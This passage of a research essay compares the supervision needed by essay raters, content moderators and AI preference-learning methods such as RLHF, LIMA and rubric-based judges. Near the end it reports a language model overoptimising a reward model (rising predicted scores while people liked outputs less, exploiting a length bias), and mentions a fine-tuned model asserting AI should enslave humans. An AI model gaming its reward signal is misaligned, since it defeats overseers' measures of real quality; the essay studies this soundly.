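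Averaging can explain how a group stays stable while its members drift. If 100 raters each move by about 0.5 logits in random directions, their average moves by only about 0.05. But if a student's essay is on the boundary between two scores and goes to a rater who has become 0.5 logits stricter, its chance of the higher score falls from 50 to 38 per cent. A programme therefore has to keep checking individual raters even if the group needs little correction.

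Some kinds of drift are also easier to correct than others. Park simulated raters who became stricter, more lenient or better at telling levels of quality apart, and used a statistical model to estimate each essay's true level from their scores. Changes in severity had little effect on how often the model got the level right, because it estimated where each rater drew the boundaries between scores. Changes in the ability to tell good essays from bad ones had a larger effect. If drift mostly affects the scale and leaves the order intact, a programme can work out most of the correction from a few essays with known scores, though it still has to apply that correction if it reports raw scores.

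### Stability without a comparison group

All of these programmes checked their raters, so the records cannot show how quickly raters would have departed from the standard without checks. Palermo suggests that training, qualification and monitoring kept the differences between raters small, but the raters could have stayed accurate on their own. To find out, a programme would have to assign some raters at random to fewer checks and compare them with the rest. Wendler and colleagues examined less frequent calibration, but their raters had already calibrated on the first day and had scored GRE essays before.

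Changes in who is scoring can also look like learning. Suppose eight raters are 85 per cent accurate and two are 65 per cent accurate, for an average of 81 per cent. If the programme dismisses the two weaker raters, the average rises to 85 per cent although nobody has improved. Following each rater separately, as Palermo and Choi and Wolfe did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a rater who leaves after a bad week has no later scores to show whether she would have recovered.

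Accuracy in these records means agreement with the programme's experts, whose own standard may drift. If the experts become slightly more generous each year and score new check answers accordingly, raters who follow them will appear stable. The programme can detect the change by having its current experts rescore old answers without seeing the original scores.

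## Observation of content moderation: when the standard is not common sense

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and they train for much longer than essay raters. Ellen Silver, Facebook's vice-president of operations, said in *Hard Questions* (2018) that new moderators get at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor, followed by practice. Attali's raters finished training and certification in 32 minutes on average, so the moderators' course was at least 150 times as long. If raters need little training because they already share most of the standard, training should take longer when the standard departs from common sense, as it seems to in moderation.

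Much of the difference, however, comes from how many standards moderators have to learn. Attali's raters learned to score essays on one topic, while Facebook's moderators learned all of its rules, as Brian Doegan, then its head of training, explained in a June 2018 interview for VICE's *How Facebook Trains Content Moderators*. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists removed posts under 14 named policies, from nudity to fraud. If the 2018 course covered as many, it spent less than six hours on each, on average. Most of Raczynski's raters who trained alone took about that long to learn four essay scales.

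The tests were also similar in size. Doegan described tests of 20 or 30 posts, or however many it took, for each type of violation. NAEP's raters score 30 to 48 answers during practice and certification for one question. Moderators also practised on a replica of the real system, which would have added an unknown number of examples.

More recent statements are vaguer. In 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported "several weeks" of training for moderators who review allegedly illegal content, including separate courses for specialities such as defamation. It called other moderators' initial training extensive but didn't say how many hours it took.

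### The length of the rules

The written rules differ more clearly from those for essays. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four platforms' policies, separating the descriptions of each label, the reasons behind the rules, and the details of what counts as a violation or an exception.

| Platform | Total words | Details | Reasons | Label descriptions |
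|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Meta's policy is nearly 90 times as long as a 300-word scoring guide. At one bit per letter, it contains more than 100,000 bits. The 200,000 choices used to train Asghari and colleagues' conventional system contain at most 200,000 bits. This comparison is crude because a reader could guess much of the policy, but people who learn from a text this long are learning from more than a few examples.

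Most of the extra length is in the details. Meta uses twice as many words as Bluesky to give its reasons, but 18 times as many to specify what counts. People may therefore agree fairly easily on what a platform should prevent but still need a lot of guidance on which posts to remove.

These counts cover only public text. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules, so Majumdar and colleagues used those of Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. A policy can also be long because a platform has more features or more cautious lawyers. Reading the policy is also a small part of the training, since at 240 words a minute, one as long as Meta's takes less than two hours.

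### From a written policy to a decision

Before moderators can apply a policy, operations staff turn it into enforcement guidelines. *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), uses a video of poppies as an example. The video may have relaxing music and still break the rules if its title offers advice on making opium. It may also have an innocent title but come from an account called "Natural Opium 4 U". The guidelines specify which parts of a post moderators should check, in what order, and how much weight to give each one.

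The guidelines may also include lists of slurs, advice for particular regions, and a ranking of violations for posts that break several rules. Some platforms build the rules into a decision tree. In one design, the moderator chooses an action, such as deleting the post. In another, she only records what the post contains, such as a false cure for COVID-19, and software determines the action. The second design takes longer but can be more precise, and the moderator relies less on her own sense of what a platform should allow.

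Facebook's new moderators began by watching experienced ones, Doegan told VICE. They then took the formal course, with lectures, examples and discussion, and practised on the replica system, where their decisions had no effect on users. Trainers used the results to coach each person on weak areas. Platforms that hire moderators through large outside contractors often train a few of each contractor's staff, who then teach the rest.

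Moderators' decisions were still checked after training. Silver described weekly audits of a sample of decisions, regular audits of the auditors, and weekly meetings where moderators could ask policy experts questions. Moderators also had refresher sessions and learned about changes to the rules. According to TSPA, a written message may be enough for a small change, while a larger change calls for new training before it takes effect.

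### What an accuracy score measures

A moderator's accuracy score usually measures agreement with an auditor. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes a method called quality sampling, in which a second reviewer checks some of the moderator's decisions. Platforms can also send moderators posts that experts have already judged, much as scoring programmes use check answers.

A moderator's rate of agreement with an auditor can be lower than the moderator's accuracy. Suppose each judges 95 per cent of posts correctly and they make their mistakes independently. If the only choices are to keep or remove a post, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Even a perfect moderator would agree with this auditor only 95 per cent of the time. Agreement can also be higher than accuracy if both learned the same mistaken reading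 of a rule.

The score also depends on what counts as a mistake. TSPA counts action under the wrong policy as an error, so a moderator and an auditor may agree that a post should be removed and still be scored as disagreeing if one calls it bullying and the other calls it hate speech.

Facebook would not tell VICE what score it expected. Doegan said the goal was 100 per cent. Carolyn Glanville, a spokeswoman, said that the real rate was surprisingly high but that no figure would satisfy the public. Some contract moderators at the services company Cognizant told the Verge, a technology news site, that they could lose their jobs over a low score. But Glanville said that probably very few people lost their jobs over a mistake, and that repeated mistakes could lead to retraining or show that a rule needed work.

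As with essay raters, small samples make such decisions risky. With 50 audited decisions a week, a moderator whose long-run score is 95 per cent will score 90 per cent or less about one week in ten.

### What the European reports leave out

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation every six months. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for these reports. Platforms published the first reports to use it by late February 2026. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the reports are now much easier to compare.

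Under the template, platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems, but reporting the accuracy of human moderators is optional. For moderators, they must report numbers, languages and qualifications, and describe the type, frequency and content of training in up to 5,000 characters. They do not have to report pass marks or audit scores.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Their table of performance figures covers only automated systems. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9 per cent for its moderation of users' content but a recall (the share of violations caught) of 0.15 per cent. When violations are rare, a system can miss almost all of them and still be highly accurate. Majumdar and colleagues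 judged only 2.7 per cent of random Bluesky posts to be unsafe, so someone who approved every post would be 97.3 per cent accurate and catch nothing.

Outsiders also cannot work out human accuracy by setting aside the automated decisions. Platforms submit a record of each decision to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues found that these records often conflict with the platforms' own reports. Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of automation but marked none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X recorded making nearly all of its decisions without automation, usually on the day the user posted the content, which the researchers consider implausible. The European Commission lists another round of reports from August 2026 for most of these platforms, but the template still makes reporting human accuracy optional.

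Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of all content on Facebook and Instagram. The figure combines removals by people and by machines, and the denominator includes all the content that nobody considered removing. If Meta removed 1 per cent of all content, for example, almost one removal in ten could be wrong and the figure would still be below 0.1 per cent.

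Complaints offer a little more detail. The table uses Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Policy | Share of removals by automated means | Posts restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

Facebook restored far fewer posts per complaint under the three policies where people made most removals than under the nudity policy, where software made nearly all of them. Its moderators may therefore make fewer clear mistakes than its software. But users may complain for different reasons under different policies, and some of the restored posts come from complaints in earlier periods. The figures also show only whether Meta reached the same decision when it reviewed a post again.

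### Review by outsiders

Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body, certified under the Digital Services Act, whose staff judge whether a platform's decision followed its own written rules. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where staff could review the content, they overturned 1,714 decisions, or 59 per cent. They overturned 52 per cent of decisions to remove a post and 63 per cent of decisions to leave one up.

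The Centre also made 7,378 default decisions in users' favour because the platform had not supplied the content. Including them would raise the share of overturned decisions to 88 per cent, but they do not measure how well anyone applied the rules.

Only contested cases reach the Centre, so even the 59 per cent is not an error rate for moderation. The same result would appear if platforms got 1 per cent of decisions wrong and people were about 140 times as likely to contest a wrong decision as a right one, or if platforms got 10 per cent wrong and people were only 13 times as likely to do so. The Centre's figures are consistent with both possibilities, and they do not separate human decisions from automated ones.

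The choice of cases matters especially for hate speech. Staff overturned 70 per cent of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. Three organisations that focus on hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases about posts left up, and presumably chose posts they thought clearly broke the rules.

Other totals have similar limits. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that EU dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved. According to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, users have won reversals of nearly 50 million platform decisions in two years. That is far fewer than the 630 million decisions that the eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' study recorded in six months, but many people never appeal.

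The Centre's results show that a long written policy leaves room for disagreement. Its staff and the platforms' moderators work from the same published rules, yet they disagreed in most of the contested cases. Some of these disagreements must be mistakes by overworked moderators or crude software. Others probably come from different readings of the rules, including internal guidance that outsiders cannot see.

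### Rules that depart from a moderator's own judgement

Moderators may need long training because the rules differ from what they would decide for themselves. Silver wrote that Facebook wanted to keep personal views out of decisions entirely, so that ideally any two moderators would treat a post the same way. Some of the rules would be hard to guess. In one case, Appeals Centre Europe found that an artistic nude photograph Facebook had removed met Meta's rules for adults because the nipples were blurred. Someone who did not know the policy might allow all artistic nudes or none, but would be unlikely to make the decision depend on blurring.

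Training also seems to change how moderators label nudity. Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that involved nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to better training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected how they labelled the samples behind the estimate. If common sense settled what counts as nudity, a change in training should have made little difference. But because the workflow also changed, training may not explain all of the increase.

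Other evidence suggests that moderators' rules and ordinary judgement mostly coincide. Researchers, not professional moderators, labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts for Majumdar and colleagues. Two of them judged each post independently, and their agreement had an unweighted Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which treats all disagreements alike. Of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, they judged 84 per cent unsafe. But the researchers knew the policy well, and a quarter of the posts came from verified organisations and were easy to approve.

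Agreement was much lower on difficult posts. Two researchers judged which decision was better in cases where two language models had applied the same policy differently. Their kappa was only 0.27. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40 per cent of the time. Extra training could give moderators a common answer to such cases, but that answer would partly be a convention.

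### Rules that keep changing

Frequent rule changes explain moderators' continuing training better than their initial course. New moderators only have to learn the current rules, but experienced ones have to learn each change and stop applying the old version. In March 2026, for example, Meta announced that it would remove posts about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a left-wing protest movement, when they also contained signs of a threat. Moderators could not have worked out that rule from their own views of either movement.

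TSPA lists rapidly changing policy among the common causes of poor decisions. Policy changes also make old training examples less useful, since an answer that was correct under last year's rule may now be wrong. NAEP can reuse scored answers for years because its rubric stays the same. A platform has to recheck its examples after each relevant change, so it needs more supervision even if its moderators forget nothing.

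But individual changes can require little supervision. If a written message is enough for a small update, moderators must already understand most of the policy around it. Frequent updates add up to a large amount of supervision, but that total doesn't show that any one update is hard to learn.

### Rare and local cases

Moderators need more examples of rare violations because they seldom see them by chance. At the rate in the Bluesky sample, 1,000 random posts contain about 27 violations. To see ten examples of each of the nine labels Bluesky mainly uses for violations, a trainee would need about 3,300 random posts if the labels were equally common, and many more if some were rare. This helps to explain why moderators need specially chosen practice posts and cannot learn everything on the job. Rarity alone does not explain an 80-hour course, because trainers can select the examples.

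Local meaning is harder to teach. Doegan told VICE that moderating hate in Turkey was very different from moderating it in Texas, and that Facebook used regional specialists to find suitable training examples. TSPA notes that a word may be a joke in Portuguese but not in English. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that local context helped determine how well language models matched moderators on disputed cases on Reddit, where volunteers moderate their own communities.

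Platforms deal with this partly by hiring people who already have the knowledge. Silver explained that Facebook wanted Spanish speakers from Mexico, not Spain, to review posts from Mexico, because it often takes a local to understand a word or the political climate. For nudity, where language seldom matters, Meta uses a worldwide pool of about 4,600 moderators. This is some of the clearest evidence in moderation that shared background replaces training, since Facebook already gave its moderators at least two working weeks of instruction and still preferred hiring people with local knowledge to teaching it.

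### How far the comparison goes

Unfamiliar rules help explain the long policies and the initial course, changing rules explain much of the upkeep, and local cases explain the hiring and the regional guidance. The platforms' figures don't show how many hours each of these adds. Having many policies also adds hours, even if each policy is easy to learn.

The evidence suggests only that people need more supervision when a standard is further from what they already believe. They may lack a fact, such as the meaning of a slur, or disagree about what a platform should allow. For example, a moderator from Spain who misreads a Mexican insult may have the same values as a colleague from Mexico.

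A platform could measure how far its rules are from common sense by having new recruits judge posts before training. If the conclusion is right, the policies on which these first judgements differ most from the rules should also take the most hours and examples to teach. Comparing policies within one platform would also remove most of the differences in breadth, staff and working conditions that separate moderation from essay scoring.

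## Machine-learning experiments: how many labels AI preference learning uses

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) taught the same standard to people and to a machine. They wanted a language model to write summaries of Reddit posts that they would judge to be good. They could not compare enough summaries on their own, so they hired raters and trained them much as a testing company does. New raters compared summaries from a shared set, and for some pairs they immediately saw the researchers' choice and the reasons for it. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. To check for rater drift, they included one standard kind of comparison in most batches, and the results stayed about the same.

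On one set of pairs, the raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. The raters therefore followed the standard about as well as the people who had set it. The reward model needed far more examples than the raters did. A 6.7-billion-parameter version trained on nearly 65,000 comparisons only began to approach one person's accuracy.

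Most of those comparisons added little. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. The last 56,000 comparisons therefore added about 3.3 points, and at that rate another 3.3 would require about half a million comparisons in total. Doubling the size of the model raised accuracy more, by about 1.8 points. Larger models usually learn more from pretraining, so a better prior may be replacing labels here.

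### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to instructions of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates took a screening test, and the researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements about which text was sensitive and which responses were better.

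The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine responses to each of another 33,000. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model trained on between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. This count overstates the supervision because pairs from the same ranking are partly redundant. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per pair. Because of this redundancy, the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if each were a separate example, learning details of the training data that did not carry over to new responses.

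The agreement rates suggest that the contractors shared much of the standard before the screening. Those who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The two groups may have compared different responses, so the second was not necessarily better, but contractors could clearly agree without being screened.

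Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when they predicted the choices of new raters. Some of the similarity between raters probably came from OpenAI's instructions, which gave several criteria with examples.

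### A thousand demonstrations

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used no preference pairs. The researchers trained a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good responses. Three quarters of these examples came from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People then compared the responses of the trained model, also called LIMA, to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

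Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. This is similar to the view that human raters need few examples because they already share most of the standard.

But 1,000 demonstrations contain much more information than 1,000 labels. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four letters a token and one bit a letter, that is about three million bits, 15 times the maximum that 200,000 choices can convey. Much of that information concerned the subject of each answer, such as how to cook an omelette, and would have taught the model little about how to answer.

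The results were also weaker where values mattered more. Only 13 of the training examples showed how to turn down a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. Ten prompts is a small sample, but the result fits the pattern in content moderation, where people need more guidance to recognise violations than to agree on what a rule is for.

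*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by defining it in terms of how long a program must be to get good performance out of a given model. For a pretrained model, the program often needs to be only kilobytes long. That is small compared with the model, but even one kilobyte is 8,000 bits, far more than the 39 bits of feedback that Attali's trainees received. Critics of the hypothesis point to tasks on which models keep improving with much more training, so a few kilobytes may not be enough for every task.

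LIMA was compared with products available in April 2023. Since then, developers have built preference datasets with tens of millions of pairs, many labelled by other models, while some researchers have produced good judges from fewer than 100.

### Wasted labels in the standard method

If current methods waste labels, a better method should reach the same result with fewer. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by comparing four ways of collecting choices and learning from them, all starting from the same language model.

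| Method | Model that writes the responses | When training takes place | Pair that goes to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the choices | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The latest version | After every 25,600 choices | Two random responses |
| Online | The current version | After every 64 choices | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | The current version | After every 64 choices | The two out of 16 whose comparison should be most informative |

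In the conventional offline method, all the labels describe responses from the starting model. As the language model improves, it writes responses unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. The online method avoids this problem by updating both models after every batch. Earlier attempts at online training tended to collapse after a while, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to every signal that the language model learned from.

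The fourth method also selects which pairs of responses raters compare. The researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates every reward separately. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and the system picks the pair for which the networks' predictions of the rater's choice vary most. If half of the networks give response A a 90 per cent chance of winning and the other half give it 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice will show which half is closer to the truth. If all the networks predict 50 per cent, the variance is zero, and the rater's choice would do little to improve their predictions.

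One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater's choice between them doesn't show which reading of the comment is right. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection produces some pairs of both kinds, and the developer pays to have them all labeled.

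Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that the conventional offline method reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that a response from the trained model would beat one from the starting model. Under these conditions, at least nine tenths of the offline method's labels were avoidable. The opening ratio of the machine's choices to Attali's 20 essays therefore falls from ten thousand to one to less than a thousand to one.

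The researchers also predict that their method would need only a million labels to match the offline method with a billion, a thousandfold gain. They fitted a curve to each method's results,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n choices, and a and b are constants. For the offline method, this extends the curve to 5,000 times as many labels as anyone used in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win almost every comparison. If either levels off earlier, the thousandfold figure could be far too high or too low. The tenfold gain is a measurement and deserves much more weight.

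Even the tenfold gain comes from simulated choices. The simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and it drew each choice with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Its choices therefore had none of the drift, circular preferences or differences in taste found among real raters. The same simulator calculated the win rates, so learning its quirks would have raised a method's win rate.

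Choosing pairs well also helped in a simpler simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. They gave 100 items hidden values and tried to recover them from noisy comparisons. Their best method works in rounds, like a chess tournament, and pairs items whose earlier results make the next outcome hard to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard method, which pairs items at random, did better only after more than 17,500. There are only 4,950 possible pairs among 100 items, so the standard method compared many of them repeatedly. The simulation ranks a fixed set of items and does not train a model to judge new ones, but it shows the same kind of waste without a language model.

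### Seventy pairs turned into written criteria

Ordinary preference learning uses preference pairs to adjust millions or billions of parameters. Auto-Rubric, the method Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, leaves the parameters unchanged and uses the pairs to write a rubric.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads a prompt, two responses and the human choice, and writes criteria that would explain the choice. The system then uses the criteria to judge the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. For pairs labelled by people, the system picked the right response 86 per cent of the time with the first criteria and 96 per cent with the revised ones.

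Criteria from different pairs overlap, so the system keeps only those that add something new. It converts each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how much ground a set of n criteria covers with

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE/(ε²n)).

E holds the lists of numbers, I is the identity matrix, ε is a tolerance the researchers set at 0.5, and the determinant (det) grows as the criteria differ more in meaning. If each list is a vector of length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the score at 0.80, while adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning raises it to 1.10. The system adds whichever criterion raises the score most and stops once new pairs no longer add much.

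It stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. The model then grouped these into a rubric with five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, full coverage, and faithfulness to the story or context. A judge model reads the rubric before comparing two responses.

Xie and colleagues tested the rubric on four benchmarks in which the better response is already known. The table gives average scores across the four. Skywork is a family of conventional reward models, and Xie and colleagues say the Qwen version was trained on 26 million pairs.

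| System | Preference pairs used for the task | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with raw examples | 5 | 79.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 0 | 81.84 |
| Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 81.98 |
| Qwen3-8B with the learned rubric | 70 | 84.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0 | 59.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the learned rubric | 70 | 61.83 |
| Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B | 40 million, going by its name | 90.93 |

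Qwen3-8B performed better with 70 preference pairs than with 26 million. The comparison is slightly uneven because the judge could reason before answering and, on three benchmarks, took a majority vote of five or ten attempts, while a conventional reward model gives one score. But the judge with the rubric also scored higher on the benchmark without voting, by 88.3 to 82.6 per cent.

The Llama results suggest the opposite. The same short rubric raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by only 2.4 points, which did not make it a good judge. The reward model built on Llama scored 31.5 points more than the zero-shot judge, and higher than every other system in the table. Large preference datasets can therefore teach a great deal to a model that starts out as a poor judge. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible, and their rubric supports this for judges that can already apply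 it.

The gains also suggest that the rubric mainly clarified how the judge should apply abilities it already had. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy on ambiguous cases in one benchmark rose from 57 to 82 per cent, while accuracy on mathematics rose by only half a point. However, judgements of factual accuracy improved by almost nine points, more than this clarification would explain. The criteria may have led the judge to check facts it would otherwise have skipped.

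### Why raw examples did not help

Giving Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, five preference pairs with no explanation lowered its average by 2.5 points. The pairs also hurt Qwen3-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet, though GPT-4o improved slightly. Human raters routinely study example essays, but theirs come with scores, a rubric and often a trainer's comments, so these results don't show that machines learn badly from examples. Once a model had turned the pairs into criteria, the same judge did better than it had with no pairs.

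Wojtowicz and colleagues offer an explanation for this difference. Language models can give sensible reasons for people's choices when asked, because they learned from text what usually matters to people. Training on the choices directly does not use those reasons. It changes the model's parameters in whatever way predicts the labels, and the result can be strange. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to assert that AI should enslave humans.

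A model can therefore have a useful prior that the standard method doesn't use. In that case, both explanations of the gap are partly right. The shared background supplies most of what a learner needs, and conventional training is inefficient because it doesn't draw on that background.

### Where the zero-shot score comes from

Qwen3-8B scored 81.84 without any of the 70 pairs, and adding them raised the score by less than three points. Most of its ability to judge must therefore come from earlier training. Part of that training is on text such as books, reviews, forum arguments and marked essays, where people often explain why one thing is better than another.

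Another part probably comes from earlier feedback. Qwen3-8B and the other judges are released assistants, which developers normally train on demonstrations and preferences. The count of 70 excludes these labels, much as the count of 20 essays excludes a rater's years at school. The judge also benefited from the training of the model that wrote the rubric, which has four times as many parameters.

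Comparing the same model at different stages can separate the effects of pretraining on text from those of later training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* does this for two small open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, before any training, after pretraining and after the later stages. The pretrained models could already perform strongly with a suitable program, but after the later stages a dramatically shorter program was enough. By this account, pretraining supplies the ability, and feedback makes it easy to use. Someone who adds 70 preference pairs after both stages will see only the small amount of supervision added at the end, not the training that came before it.

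*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains why so little data can be enough when a model already has the ability it needs. If a model has eight abilities that are equally likely to be the one its user wants, a single example that fits only one of them identifies it. The example supplies the three bits of information needed to choose among the eight, but none of the much larger amount needed to learn the ability.

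The labels can also contain hidden supervision. Xie and colleagues built a second rubric from pairs scored by GPT-4 rather than by people, and the Qwen3-8B judge averaged 84.42 with it, almost the same as with the rubric built from human labels. GPT-4 had already learned from human feedback, so this result does not show that the standard needs no human supervision.

### Written principles in place of labels

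Rater training has always relied on written rules, and AI developers increasingly rely on them too. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a short list of principles replaced human labels about which responses were harmful. A language model criticised and rewrote its own responses using a principle from the list. A model then used a principle to choose between two responses at a time, and these choices trained a preference model. People still supplied the labels about helpfulness.

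Inverse constitutional AI infers principles that would explain people's choices. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, it brought Qwen3-8B's average to 84.45, almost level with Auto-Rubric, although Auto-Rubric had a clear lead with Qwen3-32B. With two prompts that experts wrote without learning from any pairs, Qwen3-8B averaged only 82.25 and 81.99 as a judge, so the choices contained information that the experts had left out.

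Comments on individual responses can also replace many labels. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on 100 summaries, and a model used the comments to improve them. Evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human ones 19 per cent of the time before training, 44 per cent after training on the unimproved summaries, and 51 per cent after training on the improved ones instead, so the comments account for only about 7 points of the gain.

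Written criteria don't always remove the need for large datasets. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used preference pairs to generate a separate rubric for each prompt. Each rubric combined hard rules from the request with broader principles drawn from comparing good and bad responses. They discarded rubrics that led to the wrong choice. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7 per cent on their benchmarks when it wrote and applied its own rubrics without this training, and 70.1 per cent after training on the collection, which Xie and colleagues put at 35,700 pairs. On these tasks, the model needed thousands of examples to learn to write and apply good criteria.

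Written principles are easier to update than preference labels when the standard changes. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first while collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The raters needed a new instruction, but the reward model had only choices made under the old instruction to learn from, so changing its priorities would have taken new labels. OpenAI could have given the new instruction directly to a model that judges responses against written principles.

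OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, combines firm rules with broader principles and default behaviours. A text that leaves room for judgement can be short if the reader fills the gaps as the writer would. Meta's content policy leaves less to its readers, and most of its 26,000 words define exactly what counts as a violation. The length of such a document does not show how much supervision a model needs to learn to follow it.

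### Learning to judge and learning to act

An essay rater should be compared with a reward model or a judge model rather than a chatbot, because a rater only has to recognise good writing, not produce it. The resources needed to turn the model's judgements into behaviour are a separate matter.

Much of this second step needs no human labels. OpenAI trained InstructGPT against its reward model on about 31,000 further prompts that nobody had labelled. In the earlier summarisation project, the language model wrote a million summaries for the reward model to score, about 15 for each human comparison. Xie and colleagues used their 70-pair judge to label pairs of responses to real users' prompts, then trained a smaller Qwen model on the results. That model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, rose from 51.3 to 54.2 per cent. Training on labels from a Skywork reward model raised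 it to 55.1 per cent. After an adjustment that removes the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers, the judge's labels gave the higher win rate, 57.0 per cent compared with 50.3 for Skywork's.

But training a language model against a reward model can expose mistakes that ordinary tests of the reward model miss. Stiennon and colleagues trained language models with increasing pressure to score well on an early reward model. At first people liked the summaries better. With more pressure they liked them less, even though the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Their later reward models also favoured longer summaries. When raters had improved a summary by making it shorter, the largest reward model scored the improved version higher only 63 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent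 of the time.

A small bias of this kind does little harm when a judge compares ordinary summaries, but much more when a language model is trained to maximize the judge's score, because every update makes the responses that exploit the bias more common. Learning to act may therefore need further human labels even after the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, and those labels have to be on the new responses. This is also part of why the online methods of Asghari and colleagues, which kept collecting labels on the model's current responses, did so much better than the offline one.

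## Direct comparisons: people and language models on the same task

Label counts are hard to compare when people score school essays but machines learn to judge chatbot responses. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a language model the human raters' rubric and having it score the same essays.

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, compared 22 models with human raters on 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. The pupils had used source texts to argue a position, and the human raters had scored their essays from 1 to 6. Each model received the official rubric and one essay at a time, with no scored examples, so the results are zero-shot.

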